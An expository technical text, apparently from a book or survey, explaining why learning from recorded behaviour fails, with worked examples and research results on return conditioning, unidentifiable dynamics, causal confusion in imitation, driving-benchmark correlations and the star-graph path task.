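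Lack of data can be an obstacle even when each action has a fixed outcome. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the first choice selects one of two branches. Each right move gives a reward of 1 in the better branch and 0.5 in the worse one. The people in the data make the right move only one time in ten in the better branch, and half the time in the worse one. A return of 5 then comes from the worse branch about 100 times as often as from the better one. To favor the better branch, a target return has to exceed H/2, the most the worse branch can give over H steps. For runs of 20 steps, at most about one recording in ten billion has a return that high.

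Methods based on dynamic programming avoid this obstacle because they learn from single steps. They estimate what each action is worth from its reward and the value of the state it leads to, so they can combine the good parts of different runs. Conditioning on the return of a whole run cannot do this in general. On recordings of a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where doing well required combining parts of different runs, the dynamic-programming methods did much better. On 25 good but imperfect human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen, the Decision Transformer did best. So conditioning on returns is a reasonable choice when the data is good and chance plays little part. It is also simple, like other supervised learning, whereas dynamic programming with neural networks is often unstable.

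Asking for a higher return than the data contains is also risky. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that existing methods follow the target up to about the best return in the data, but perform much worse when the target is higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still lists near-deterministic dynamics among the method's requirements, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that users must choose target returns carefully.

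### Judging a move by how others would continue

A model that conditions on success can also underrate a good move because the players in its data rarely followed it up well. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) calls this predictor-policy incoherence. In its example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever comes later, and every other sequence loses.

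Suppose the data comes from players who choose at random. A run starts with a diamond and wins with probability ½ · ¼ = 1/8, since the player must also choose diamonds in the next two rounds. It starts with a heart and wins with probability ½ · ½ = 1/4. Therefore

P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

When conditioned on a win, the model starts with a heart two times out of three, although a diamond would be better. After a first diamond, it would choose diamonds in both later rounds, because no other continuation wins. But its first choice reflects how the random players in the data continued, and they usually failed to follow a first diamond with two more. The hidden variable is now the policy that chose the later moves.

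Douglas and colleagues measure incoherence by how much a policy would change if one conditioned it on success. The measure is

κ(π) = Σ D_KL( π(a | s, success) ‖ π(a | s) )

with the sum running over all states and D_KL standing for the KL divergence. It is zero if conditioning on success would change nothing.

### Retraining on the model's own actions

Both failures come from data in which someone else chose the actions, and Douglas and colleagues propose to repair them by retraining the model on runs in which it chose the actions itself. (Broader methods for training on self-produced states are a subject of their own.) In the card game, one lets the conditioned model play, keeps the runs that won, and trains on those. Repeating this gives the following results:

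| Rounds of conditioning on a win | Diamond as first choice | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

In the first round, the model's opening move gets worse, but the model learns to finish a run of diamonds. After that, opening with a diamond always wins in the model's own games, and its odds of opening with a diamond double each round.

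Douglas and colleagues prove that the policy converges to an optimal one and that its incoherence goes to zero. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a single success-or-failure reward at the end, and a starting policy that gives every action some chance. For a decision with one step, the probability of action a after k rounds is proportional to

π₀(a) · P(success | a)^k

where π₀ is the starting policy. In the example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues in which no target was good enough, the share of good choices rises from 5 to 50, then 95, then 99.7 percent.

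This repair depends on choosing the right goal. If "success" means winning 10 in the gamble, retraining will never teach the model to take the sure +1, because only gamblers succeed. The theorem covers cases where the aim is to make one event as likely as possible, but it does not fix a target return that people reach only through luck.

In principle, one round of retraining on the model's own runs is enough to fix self-delusion. When the model picks boxes itself, half of its picks reveal a frog. A model trained on these runs learns that a pick finds the prize with probability ½, the same value as under do(a). The training data need not include θ or what the expert would have done, but the prize must be hidden anew in each run, independently of the model's pick. If half of the training runs came from the expert and were not marked as such, the repair would be weaker, and the model would learn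 a probability of ¾.

Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that opens when 15 switches match a secret code. The first ten positions of the code were always the same, and the last five changed from game to game. The experts in the data knew the whole code, while the small transformer that imitated them could learn only the fixed part. Since the experts always opened the lock in the end, the model predicted success after its own guesses too. Fine-tuning on its own games, with the failures labeled as failures, brought these predictions much closer to the truth:

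| Training | Delusion (KL divergence from the true chance of success) | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games only | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then the model's own | 0.18 | 17.1% |
| Random games only | not reported | 0.05% |

For comparison, a model that was certain of success when the true chance was one in four would have a divergence of 1.39. Retraining reduced the false confidence about eightfold but hardly improved the model's ability to open the lock. This is unsurprising, because a model that recognizes its guess may be wrong still lacks the missing five digits. It could have tried more combinations after a failure, but the small gain suggests that it rarely did so successfully.

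The second experiment used tic-tac-toe. Douglas and colleagues trained a transformer on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning, and had it play against random opponents. They then fine-tuned it twice on 10,000 of its own games, in which it always moved first. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5:

| | Score when moving first | Score when moving second | Incoherence when moving first | Incoherence when moving second |
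|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned on winning | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round of fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The model played better, mostly after the first round, but its measured incoherence fell and then rose again. Douglas and colleagues note that their theory guarantees a decline only in the limit of many rounds. The scores support the idea that retraining helps, but the model could have improved for other reasons, and the incoherence measurements do not show that this fault went away. Both experiments used small models and simple games.

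The retraining data must also contain real outcomes. If a model generates the contents of the box as well as its own pick, it will write "prize" every time, as in the expert's recordings. Training on such runs would leave its predicted probability of winning at 1. Ortega and colleagues warn that text written by a language model has the same effect when it ends up in later training data, where it can only confirm the model's existing errors.

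## Why a model that predicts logged data may not know what actions do

A system can use an expert's recordings to learn a dynamics model instead of copying the expert. The model predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and the system can then search it for actions with good results. This is called model-based reinforcement learning when the system aims to maximize a reward. The model has to be right about actions the expert never took, and a perfect fit to the recordings doesn't guarantee that.

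### Four models of the same van

In the scalar van example, x is the distance from the center line and u is the steering correction:

x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t)

The number a describes how the distance changes without steering, and b how far one unit of steering moves the van. The true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1. The expert always plays u = −kx with k = 0.25, so every recorded step satisfies

x(t+1) = (a − bk)x(t) = 0.95x(t)

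The recordings determine a − bk and nothing more about a and b. Every pair with a − 0.25b = 0.95 fits them exactly:

| Model | a | b | Distance per step, expert steering | Distance per step, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.2 | 1 | Shrinks 5% | Grows 20% |
| Weak steering | 0.975 | 0.1 | Shrinks 5% | Shrinks 2.5% |
| Useless steering | 0.95 | 0 | Shrinks 5% | Shrinks 5% |
| Reversed steering | 0.894 | −0.224 | Shrinks 5% | Shrinks 10.6% |

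The second model implies that doing nothing is safe. If the van starts 0.01 from the center and nobody steers, this model predicts a distance of 0.006 after 20 steps, while the true distance is 0.38. Gradient descent finds the fourth model if it starts from a = b = 0. A planner that used this model would steer away from the center.

Longer recordings don't help, even if the road has bumps. A bump changes x, but the expert still responds with −0.25x, so more data from a bumpy road only makes the estimate of the 0.95 more precise.

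Here the learner sees everything the expert sees, unlike in the box game, where the expert acted on something hidden. But the recordings contain only one action for each state, so they provide no evidence about the effect of do(u) for any other u.

Control engineers have long known that feedback makes it harder to estimate a system's dynamics from data, a task they call system identification. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an example in which an experiment without feedback determines both parameters of a process. When a feedback controller of unknown strength is added, the data no longer determine the strength of the process separately from that of the controller.

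### Adding independent variation

Suppose someone adds a small random correction e to the expert's steering, independent of x, so that u = −kx + e. Then

x(t+1) = (a − bk)x(t) + be(t)

Regressing the next state on x and e now gives a − bk and b separately, and since k is known, we can calculate a. Without bumps, a single correction is enough. For example, at x = 0.01 the expert's own action would take the van to 0.0095. Adding e = 0.001 moves the van to 0.0105 instead, while the weak-steering model predicts 0.0096.

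With bumps, the standard error of b after N steps is about σ/(s√N), where σ is the standard deviation of the bumps and s is the standard deviation of the added corrections. If the corrections are as large as the bumps, it takes about 100 steps to reduce the standard error to 0.1. If they are a tenth as large, it takes about 10,000 steps. Larger corrections give faster estimates but disturb the van more.

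Some controllers supply the variation themselves. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) shows that engineers need no added signal if the controller is complex enough, or reacts with enough delay, relative to the system. If the van's driver reacted one step late, for example, the recordings would follow

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.25x(t−1)

The two coefficients are now separate, and a regression can find both as long as bumps keep successive states from being proportional. Recordings from a second driver would also make it possible to find both. If the second driver has k = 0.35, the distance shrinks by 15 percent a step, and comparing the two drivers gives b = 1.

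Learning the effect of each control requires data in which the controls vary independently. *Unidentifiability of System Dynamics* (2023) proves that a linear system's dynamics cannot be identified if the inputs stay within a space of fewer dimensions than there are controls. For instance, if two motors always receive the same command, the data show only their combined effect. Similarly, according to *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026), an experiment that reaches only part of the state space identifies only part of the system, although standard methods can still recover that part.

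### How a planner finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner uses the weak-steering model to minimize the sum of x² + 10u² over a long run. The best rule in this model is u = −0.15x. The model predicts that the distance will shrink by 4 percent a step under this rule, but on the real van it grows by 5 percent a step. With the true model, the planner would have chosen u = −0.49x.

A wrong model can also lead to good control. If the penalty on steering is smaller, so that the planner minimizes x² + u², the weak-steering model gives the rule u = −0.74x, which brings the van back much faster than the expert does. The model understates the effect of steering, but the planner's larger corrections happen to compensate.

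Searching through many plans makes errors more harmful, because the planner picks the plan with the best *predicted* result. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The winning plan's score is then about 3.2 points too high on average, compared with about 1.5 if there were only 10 plans. A more thorough search therefore leads to a larger overestimate, even though the model has no overall bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this model exploitation. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong, or may act in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate one.

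Long plans add another source of error, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. If the one-step error is at most ε and the model multiplies differences between states by at most L per step, the error after H steps is at most

ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

For L = 1.05, that is about 13ε after 10 steps and 2,600ε after 100. For L = 0.95, it never exceeds 20ε.

Common remedies are to plan only a few steps ahead and to train several models, treating differences between their predictions as a warning. In the van example, models that start training from different values of a and b end up at different points on the line a − 0.25b = 0.95, so their predictions of what happens without steering differ. But if they all start from zero, they all end up as the same reversed-steering model, and there are no differences to serve as a warning.

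### Likelihood and reward

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) measured how well a model's predictive accuracy indicates its value for control. They call it objective mismatch when a model is trained to give high likelihood to the next state and then used to earn reward. They trained 1,000 models for balancing a simulated pole on a cart and 2,400 for making a simulated two-legged robot (half cheetah) run. For each model, they computed the log-likelihood of recorded next states and the average reward over ten trials in which a planner used the model.

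The correlation between the two depended on which recordings they used to compute the likelihood:

| Source of the recordings | Cart and pole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs by the learning system itself | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

On the cart task, reward was most closely related to accuracy in the states a good controller visits, and almost unrelated to accuracy over the whole state space. The half-cheetah results don't fit this pattern. Lambert and colleagues connect the low value of 0.07 to early runs in which the robot got into a position it couldn't recover from. The table is good evidence that likelihood is an unreliable guide to reward, but it doesn't show that any one kind of recording always gives the best guide.

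They also followed individual cart models through training. The reward peaked and then declined while the error on held-out data was still slowly improving.

Another test started with a cart model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of 180, and searched for one that earned less. The search changed only the last layer, about 1 percent of the parameters, and penalized any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that a model can predict well and control badly, though ordinary training doesn't search for such models.

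The problem comes partly from how the data are collected. In the classical approach, engineers design experiments that cover the whole range of states and actions, whereas a reinforcement learner mostly collects data on the way to its goal. Lambert and colleagues trained cart models on the task of keeping the cart at position zero, then used the planner to hold it at other positions. Performance dropped as the target moved farther from zero, into regions with less training data.

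As a first remedy, they weighted training toward states and actions near the best known trajectory. The system then learned the cart task from less data. But when they trained only on points very close to that trajectory, performance declined, because the model predicted poorly once the planner strayed from it. The method also requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Eysenbach and colleagues instead train the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on expected reward, so updating either one raises the bound. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, survey these and other remedies and consider the best way to train the model an open question.

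### Predicting several steps at once

When feeding predictions back into a model magnifies its errors, one can instead train a model to predict the state several steps ahead directly from the current state and the planned actions. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, reported that this led to better choices of action. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning with Imperfect Models*, analyzed linear systems and found that the benefit depends on whether the model's input includes the full state.

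If it does, the one-step model is more accurate. Error from limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/N for both models, but the direct model needs more data to reach the same accuracy because it estimates separate coefficients for every future step. A one-step model trained to minimize its error over several steps falls between the two.

With incomplete or noisy observations, a model trained directly on multi-step predictions does better than a one-step model applied repeatedly. Suppose the true state shrinks by 10 percent a step apart from random disturbances, and half the variance of each sensor reading is noise. The best one-step prediction multiplies the reading by 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45, where the 0.5 corrects for the noise. Repeating this for five steps multiplies the reading by 0.45⁵, about 0.02. But only the original reading contained sensor noise, so it needs only one correction, and the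 best five-step multiplier is 0.9⁵ · 0.5, about 0.30. A model trained directly on five-step predictions learns this number. More data would not fix the repeated one-step model, because it treats the latest reading as the full state.

The error can also go the other way. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026), a longer follow-up, includes a system in which the influence of the past fades by about 10 percent a step in the long run. In the fitted one-step model, which has a multiplier of 0.99, it fades by only 1 percent a step.

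The follow-up also used the models for control, with a planner that looked 20 steps ahead. In one system with incomplete observations, only the direct multi-step model produced a stable loop. When the models saw the full state, the one-step model trained on multi-step error predicted better than the direct model, but its control performance improved more slowly with additional data.

These results assume that the training inputs are random and independent of the state, so the data already contain the variation that the van's recordings lack. Multi-step training cannot supply that variation. For every H, any model with a − 0.25b = 0.95 exactly predicts the recorded distance after H steps, which is 0.95^H times the starting distance.

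### What a robust agent must have learned

The expert driver doesn't need to know a and b either. Many steering rules keep the van stable, and an observer can't work out a and b from k. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) notes that a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state. The theorem is often quoted as proof of a much stronger claim, that every good controller must contain a model of its system.

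Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result for agents that perform well under many changes to their environment. Someone alters the environment, for example by fixing a variable or shifting its value, and tells the agent what changed. The agent then makes one decision. Its regret is how far its expected result falls short of the best possible one. If the regret is small for every such change, one can use the agent's decisions to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect the result, including variables the agent never observes. For small regret, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may miss weak causal links. With zero regret, the reconstruction is exact in almost all environments.

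The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a driver must choose a speed without seeing whether the road is icy. Driving slowly costs 1, and driving fast costs 5 on ice and nothing otherwise, so driving fast is better as long as the probability of ice is below 0.2. Now someone ices the road with probability q, which the driver knows, and otherwise leaves it alone. If p is the natural probability of ice, the total probability is

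q + (1 − q)p

If a driver who always chooses correctly switches to the slow speed at q = 1/9, an observer can infer, without looking at the road, that p, the frequency of ice, is 0.1.

The assumptions are demanding. The changes have to cover every relevant variable, and the observer has to know what the agent is trying to achieve. The agent's decision also must not affect the environment it is judged on, so the result does not cover tasks like steering a van. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks but did not prove it.

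Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, its rules stay fixed, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal made up of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. Its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for every goal of this kind. Let P be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ with

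|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The estimate comes from giving the agent either-or goals and observing which option it pursues. For example, the agent could choose between making a button open a door at most 30 times in 100 presses and making it open the door more than 30 times. Its choice indicates which outcome is more likely.

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.075. With the same n and δ, the bound is 0.0047 for an event with probability 0.001, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the standard while being badly wrong about how often an action causes a rare accident.

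The guarantee also does not hold for agents that only pursue immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for goals that must be reached in one step gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

Both theorems assume an agent that already performs well across many changes or goals. They don't show that training on recordings produces such an agent, and a policy that imitates one driver on one road may not meet their conditions. They show that the policy as a whole contains the same information as the model, but not that a network stores its model in a separate component or consults it when choosing actions. Richens and Everitt add that an agent cannot learn a causal model, and so cannot be robust in their sense, if its training data don't determine that model.

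### Inferring an agent's model from its behavior

The theorems also assume that the observer can see what the agent would do under every change or for every goal, which is far more than ordinary records of behavior contain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies the more common situation in which an observer has seen an agent act only in some circumstances and wants to infer what it would do under an intervention.

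One proof constructs a causal model that matches the observed interactions exactly but makes the effect of a variable Z on the outcome as unfavorable as possible. Where the observations don't determine the outcome, the model sets it to 0 for one value of Z and to 1 for the other. Suppose Z had the first value in 70 percent of the observed cases, with a success rate of 80 percent, and the second value in the rest, with a success rate of 50 percent. Setting Z to the first value everywhere then gives a success rate of at least 0.7 · 0.8 = 0.56, and setting it to the second gives at most 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.85. The effect of choosing the first value over the second could therefore be as low as 0.56 − 0.85 = −0.29. Swapping the 0s and 1s assigned to the undetermined outcomes gives +0.71. Both models fit all the observations, but an agent guided by one could prefer the first value of Z while an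 agent guided by the other could prefer the second.

Two drivers whose recordings are identical can behave differently when the van changes. One always steers with u = −0.25x out of habit. The other knows a and b and chooses the steering that shrinks the van's distance from the center by 5 percent a step. On the original van, that steering is also u = −0.25x. On a van with a = 1.3, the second driver switches to u = −0.35x and stays on the road, while the first keeps the old rule and the van's distance from the center grows by 5 percent a step.

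## Shortcuts that predict the expert's next action and fail in use

Two policies can predict the same driver's actions equally well while relying on different parts of the scene. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both reach a low training error. On the road, the second network brakes for pedestrians, but the first brakes only when the light is already on.

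The light is an effect of braking, but the first network has learned to treat it as a cause, an error called causal confusion. This differs from self-delusion in the box game, where the expert knew something the learner couldn't see. Here the learner sees everything the expert used, plus a variable that accompanies the expert's actions.

### Repeating the last action

Suppose a car records 10 frames a second and its driver brakes for 2 seconds out of every 20. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only when braking starts or stops, which is 2 frames in 200, or 1 percent. Another policy uses the images of the road and gets 2 percent of the frames wrong. The first policy has half the error on recordings, but when it drives, it repeats its own previous action, so it starts out not braking and never brakes.

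If the images fully determine the driver's action, a policy that interprets them perfectly makes no errors and predicts better than one that copies the driver's previous action. In practice, a network learns to copy the previous action long before it learns to recognize a pedestrian, and copying leaves so little error that the training signal for learning anything more is weak.

To test how much harm this does, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five simulated tasks: driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper) and playing three Atari games, where they displayed the action as a small number on the screen. They also trained identical networks on the same demonstrations without this information. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations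 to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, they had a lower error on held-out recordings than the others but played worse.

Realistic driving shows the same pattern. Dequan Wang and four co-authors had trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with and without a record of the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
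| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence of causal confusion. "Strong" may overstate it a little, because the number of collisions varied widely between runs, and a longer history also gives a policy more inputs that can look unfamiliar. History isn't harmful in itself, since seeing more past camera frames could help the robots that Zeng and colleagues tested.

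### Finding out which inputs the expert used

Each of n input variables either influences the expert or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, about a billion for 30 variables. In their remedy, de Haan and colleagues train a single network on randomly chosen sets, hiding the other variables each time, so that it contains a policy for every set.

The right policy can't be identified from recordings alone, so the next step is to intervene, either by running some of the policies and comparing their total rewards or by asking the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagree most. A linear regression then estimates how much each variable helps or hurts, so there is no need to try every set of variables.

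On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right variables and close most of the gap in reward. Asking the expert also worked on these two tasks and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. On the Atari games, trial runs helped but asking the expert didn't.

The method needs either a reward signal or an expert who can answer questions, and many imitation projects have neither. It also needs inputs that separate causes from everything else. Scrambling the MountainCar variables so that each input mixed several of them lowered the reward from −137 to −145 after trial runs and from −140 to −165 after expert questions. For images, a second network first had to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat even without the misleading symbol.

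Two later methods need less. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) requires only the ability to choose the state in which a run starts. For example, if the expert's first action is the same whether a run starts with the brake light on or off, the light can be hidden from the learner. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides a variable the expert uses, and it demonstrates the method on two simple control systems. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the previous action is the misleading variable. This allows training on recordings alone, but protects against only that shortcut.

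### How well offline error predicts driving

Holding back some recordings for a test doesn't expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works on those recordings too. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well such open-loop tests predict driving. They trained 45 steering networks in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, with between 12 minutes and 80 hours of data and various architectures and training methods. They tested the networks repeatedly during training, comparing the squared steering error on recordings with the share of 25 trips each network completed in an unfamiliar town. The strength of the correlation depended on the recordings:

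| Recordings used to measure the steering error | Correlation with success (absolute value) |
|---|---|
| Forward camera, undisturbed driving | 0.39 |
| Forward camera, steering disturbed at times | 0.54 |
| Three cameras, two of them turned 30 degrees to the side | 0.77 |

A correlation of 0.39 means steering error accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in success. Adding images from the side cameras raises this share to about 59 percent. These images show roughly what a car would see if it pointed the wrong way, much like the rotated images in Pomerleau's training. All three correlations cover only the half of the networks with the lowest offline error. Leaving out the worst networks usually weakens a correlation, so these figures may understate how useful offline error is for weeding out very bad networks.

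Changing the error measure also raised the correlation. With the forward camera alone, it rose to 0.61 for absolute error and to 0.65 for the share of frames in which a network predicted the wrong direction (left, right or straight ahead). Surprisingly, adding up errors over several consecutive frames did not raise the correlation.

Codevilla and colleagues also compared two networks with similar prediction errors. One completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Such mistakes hardly change the average error. Both networks saw only the current image and speed, so copying earlier steering probably doesn't explain the difference. Low offline error can fail to produce good driving for several reasons, and a weak correlation between the two isn't enough to identify the cause.

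### Newer driving tests

Many later systems plan a path for the next few seconds, and a common open-loop test measures how far that path is from the human driver's. According to *LaWanle* (2026), this measure rewards a model for continuing the car's current motion. One simple network matched the best results on a standard set of recordings using only the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration, with no view of the road.

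NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, simulates the planned path for four seconds among recorded traffic and scores collisions, staying on the road, progress, safety margins and comfort. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes on which other cars react. For the eight planners with both scores, the rank correlation was 0.90. The older distance measure predicted driving quality much less well. Its rank correlation with driving quality across seven planners is −0.14 when calculated from the scores listed in the paper, though the paper reports −0.36, and a good error measure would come close to −1.

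Even with a correlation of 0.90, the two tests disagreed about some planners:

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |

SafeDrive had the best collision score of all eight planners on NAVSIM but came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. Driving slightly too slowly barely lowers the score in a four-second test, but on a whole route it can make the car miss green lights and run out of time. Across the eight planners, the progress score alone had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop driving, compared with 0.45 for the collision score.

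Eight planners are a small sample, and they differ in cameras, network size and training data. Repeating a closed-loop run with the same planner can also change its score by about 5 points. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports a less encouraging result, that NAVSIM scores near human level only weakly reflect closed-loop driving. One likely reason is that NAVSIM never shows a model the camera views that result from its own plan. *LaWanle* points out that this is true even of the second version, which adds views from near the human driver's path.

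Open-loop error can still be a good guide to closed-loop performance when the models being compared are alike. Wang and colleagues cite results from Waymo, the self-driving company, in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fell together predictably as one family of models received more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different architectures.

Some of the disagreement has causes other than learned shortcuts. Open-loop scores often penalize a path that is safe but different from the human's, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes. A planned path can also be close to the human's but hard for the car's controller to follow, a problem that *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) addresses. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends using open-loop scores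 only as auxiliary indicators.

### A path-finding task that teacher forcing spoils

A driving policy with the previous action in its input receives one of the expert's past decisions, while a language model under teacher forcing receives all of them. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task in which having all of them prevents the model from learning the task.

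Several paths lead outward from a central node and never meet. The model receives a shuffled list of all the connections, the start node, and the goal node, which is the end of one path. It must write out the path from start to goal. For example, if the paths are 7→3→9→4 and 7→1→8→2 and the goal is 4, the answer is 7, 3, 9, 4.

The only choice is whether to go from 7 to 3 or to 1, and it is easiest to make by working backward from the goal. Only 9 leads to 4, and only 3 leads to 9, so the first step must be to 3. But in training, the model sees the 3 before it has to predict the 9, so it can find the 9 by looking up where 3 leads. It can find every later node the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

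They trained a small transformer, the larger pretrained model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a network of a different design, on 200,000 such graphs each. On new graphs of exactly the same shape, all three did about as well as guessing, or worse. The table shows the share of correct paths for GPT-2 Large, with the start node included in the path length:

| Paths | Nodes per path | Guessing | Ordinary training | Answer reversed | Teacherless training |
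|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

Reversing the answer means writing the path from the goal back to the start, which turns every step into a simple lookup. In teacherless training, a meaningless symbol replaces each node of the answer in the input, so the model has to work out the whole path from the graph. This removes the shortcut but makes the task much harder. GPT-2 Large could not learn graphs with the longest paths or with 20 paths, the small transformer learned only the easiest graph, and Mamba learned none. When training succeeded, the model learned the nodes near the goal first, which suggests that it had found the solution of working backward from the goal.

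High per-token accuracy can hide the failure. With two paths of 20 nodes each, the model must predict 19 nodes after the start. If it guesses the first and looks up the other 18, its accuracy under teacher forcing is 97 percent, but it finds the right path only half the time.

### Why the first step stays unlearned

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the first node is very hard to learn once the later nodes no longer contribute, even though training still penalizes getting it wrong. The backward solution consists of several lookups in a row, and a mistake in any of them makes the first node wrong, so a partly correct method earns no credit. If each of 5 lookups had 10 candidate operations, the model would have to find the right combination among 100,000. With 20 lookups, there would be 10²⁰ combinations.

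An additional experiment supports this account. GPT-2 Large still did no better than guessing when it was trained to predict only the first node, without the later ones. The cheat therefore seems to do harm by removing the help that the later nodes would have given, rather than by pushing the model into a bad solution.

The failure doesn't contradict the log-loss guarantee from Foster and colleagues. The models fitted nearly all their training graphs perfectly, including the first nodes, which they could do by memorizing the graphs. For such large networks, 200,000 examples are far too few for the guarantee to rule out memorization.

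### A wrong predictor and a drifting one

On the star graphs, the model gets the first decision wrong, before it has made any errors that could accumulate. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node, the small transformer completed even 40-node paths almost perfectly. This failure differs from error accumulation, where the model has learned the task but small errors build up over many steps.

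They conclude that a program that detects errors and backtracks could help with accumulating errors but could not fix a model that never learned the plan. This is too strong for the star graph, where a program could check whether the path ends at the goal and try again if it doesn't. On a graph with five paths, that would take about five attempts. But the program would then be doing the search that the model failed to learn. If a task required ten such decisions in a row and only the end result could be checked, guessing would take nearly ten million attempts on average.

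### How general the failure is

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, argues that teacher forcing is not the whole explanation. He shows that models can learn the task with teacher forcing in other settings, and that part of the difficulty lies in how the graph is represented. For example, training on the same graph with several different goals improved results for a variety of models, probably because the connections stay the same while the correct first step changes, which encourages the model to attend to the goal.

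*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also kept ordinary next-token training and changed only the data. In some training examples, the researchers inserted a few nodes from later in the path before the first step. On graphs with 2, 5 and 20 paths of five nodes, accuracy rose from chance to 100 percent, even when the model wrote its answer in the usual way. With two paths of ten nodes, accuracy stayed near 50 percent unless the model first wrote some later nodes itself as a subgoal. In the best version, this raised accuracy to 91 percent.

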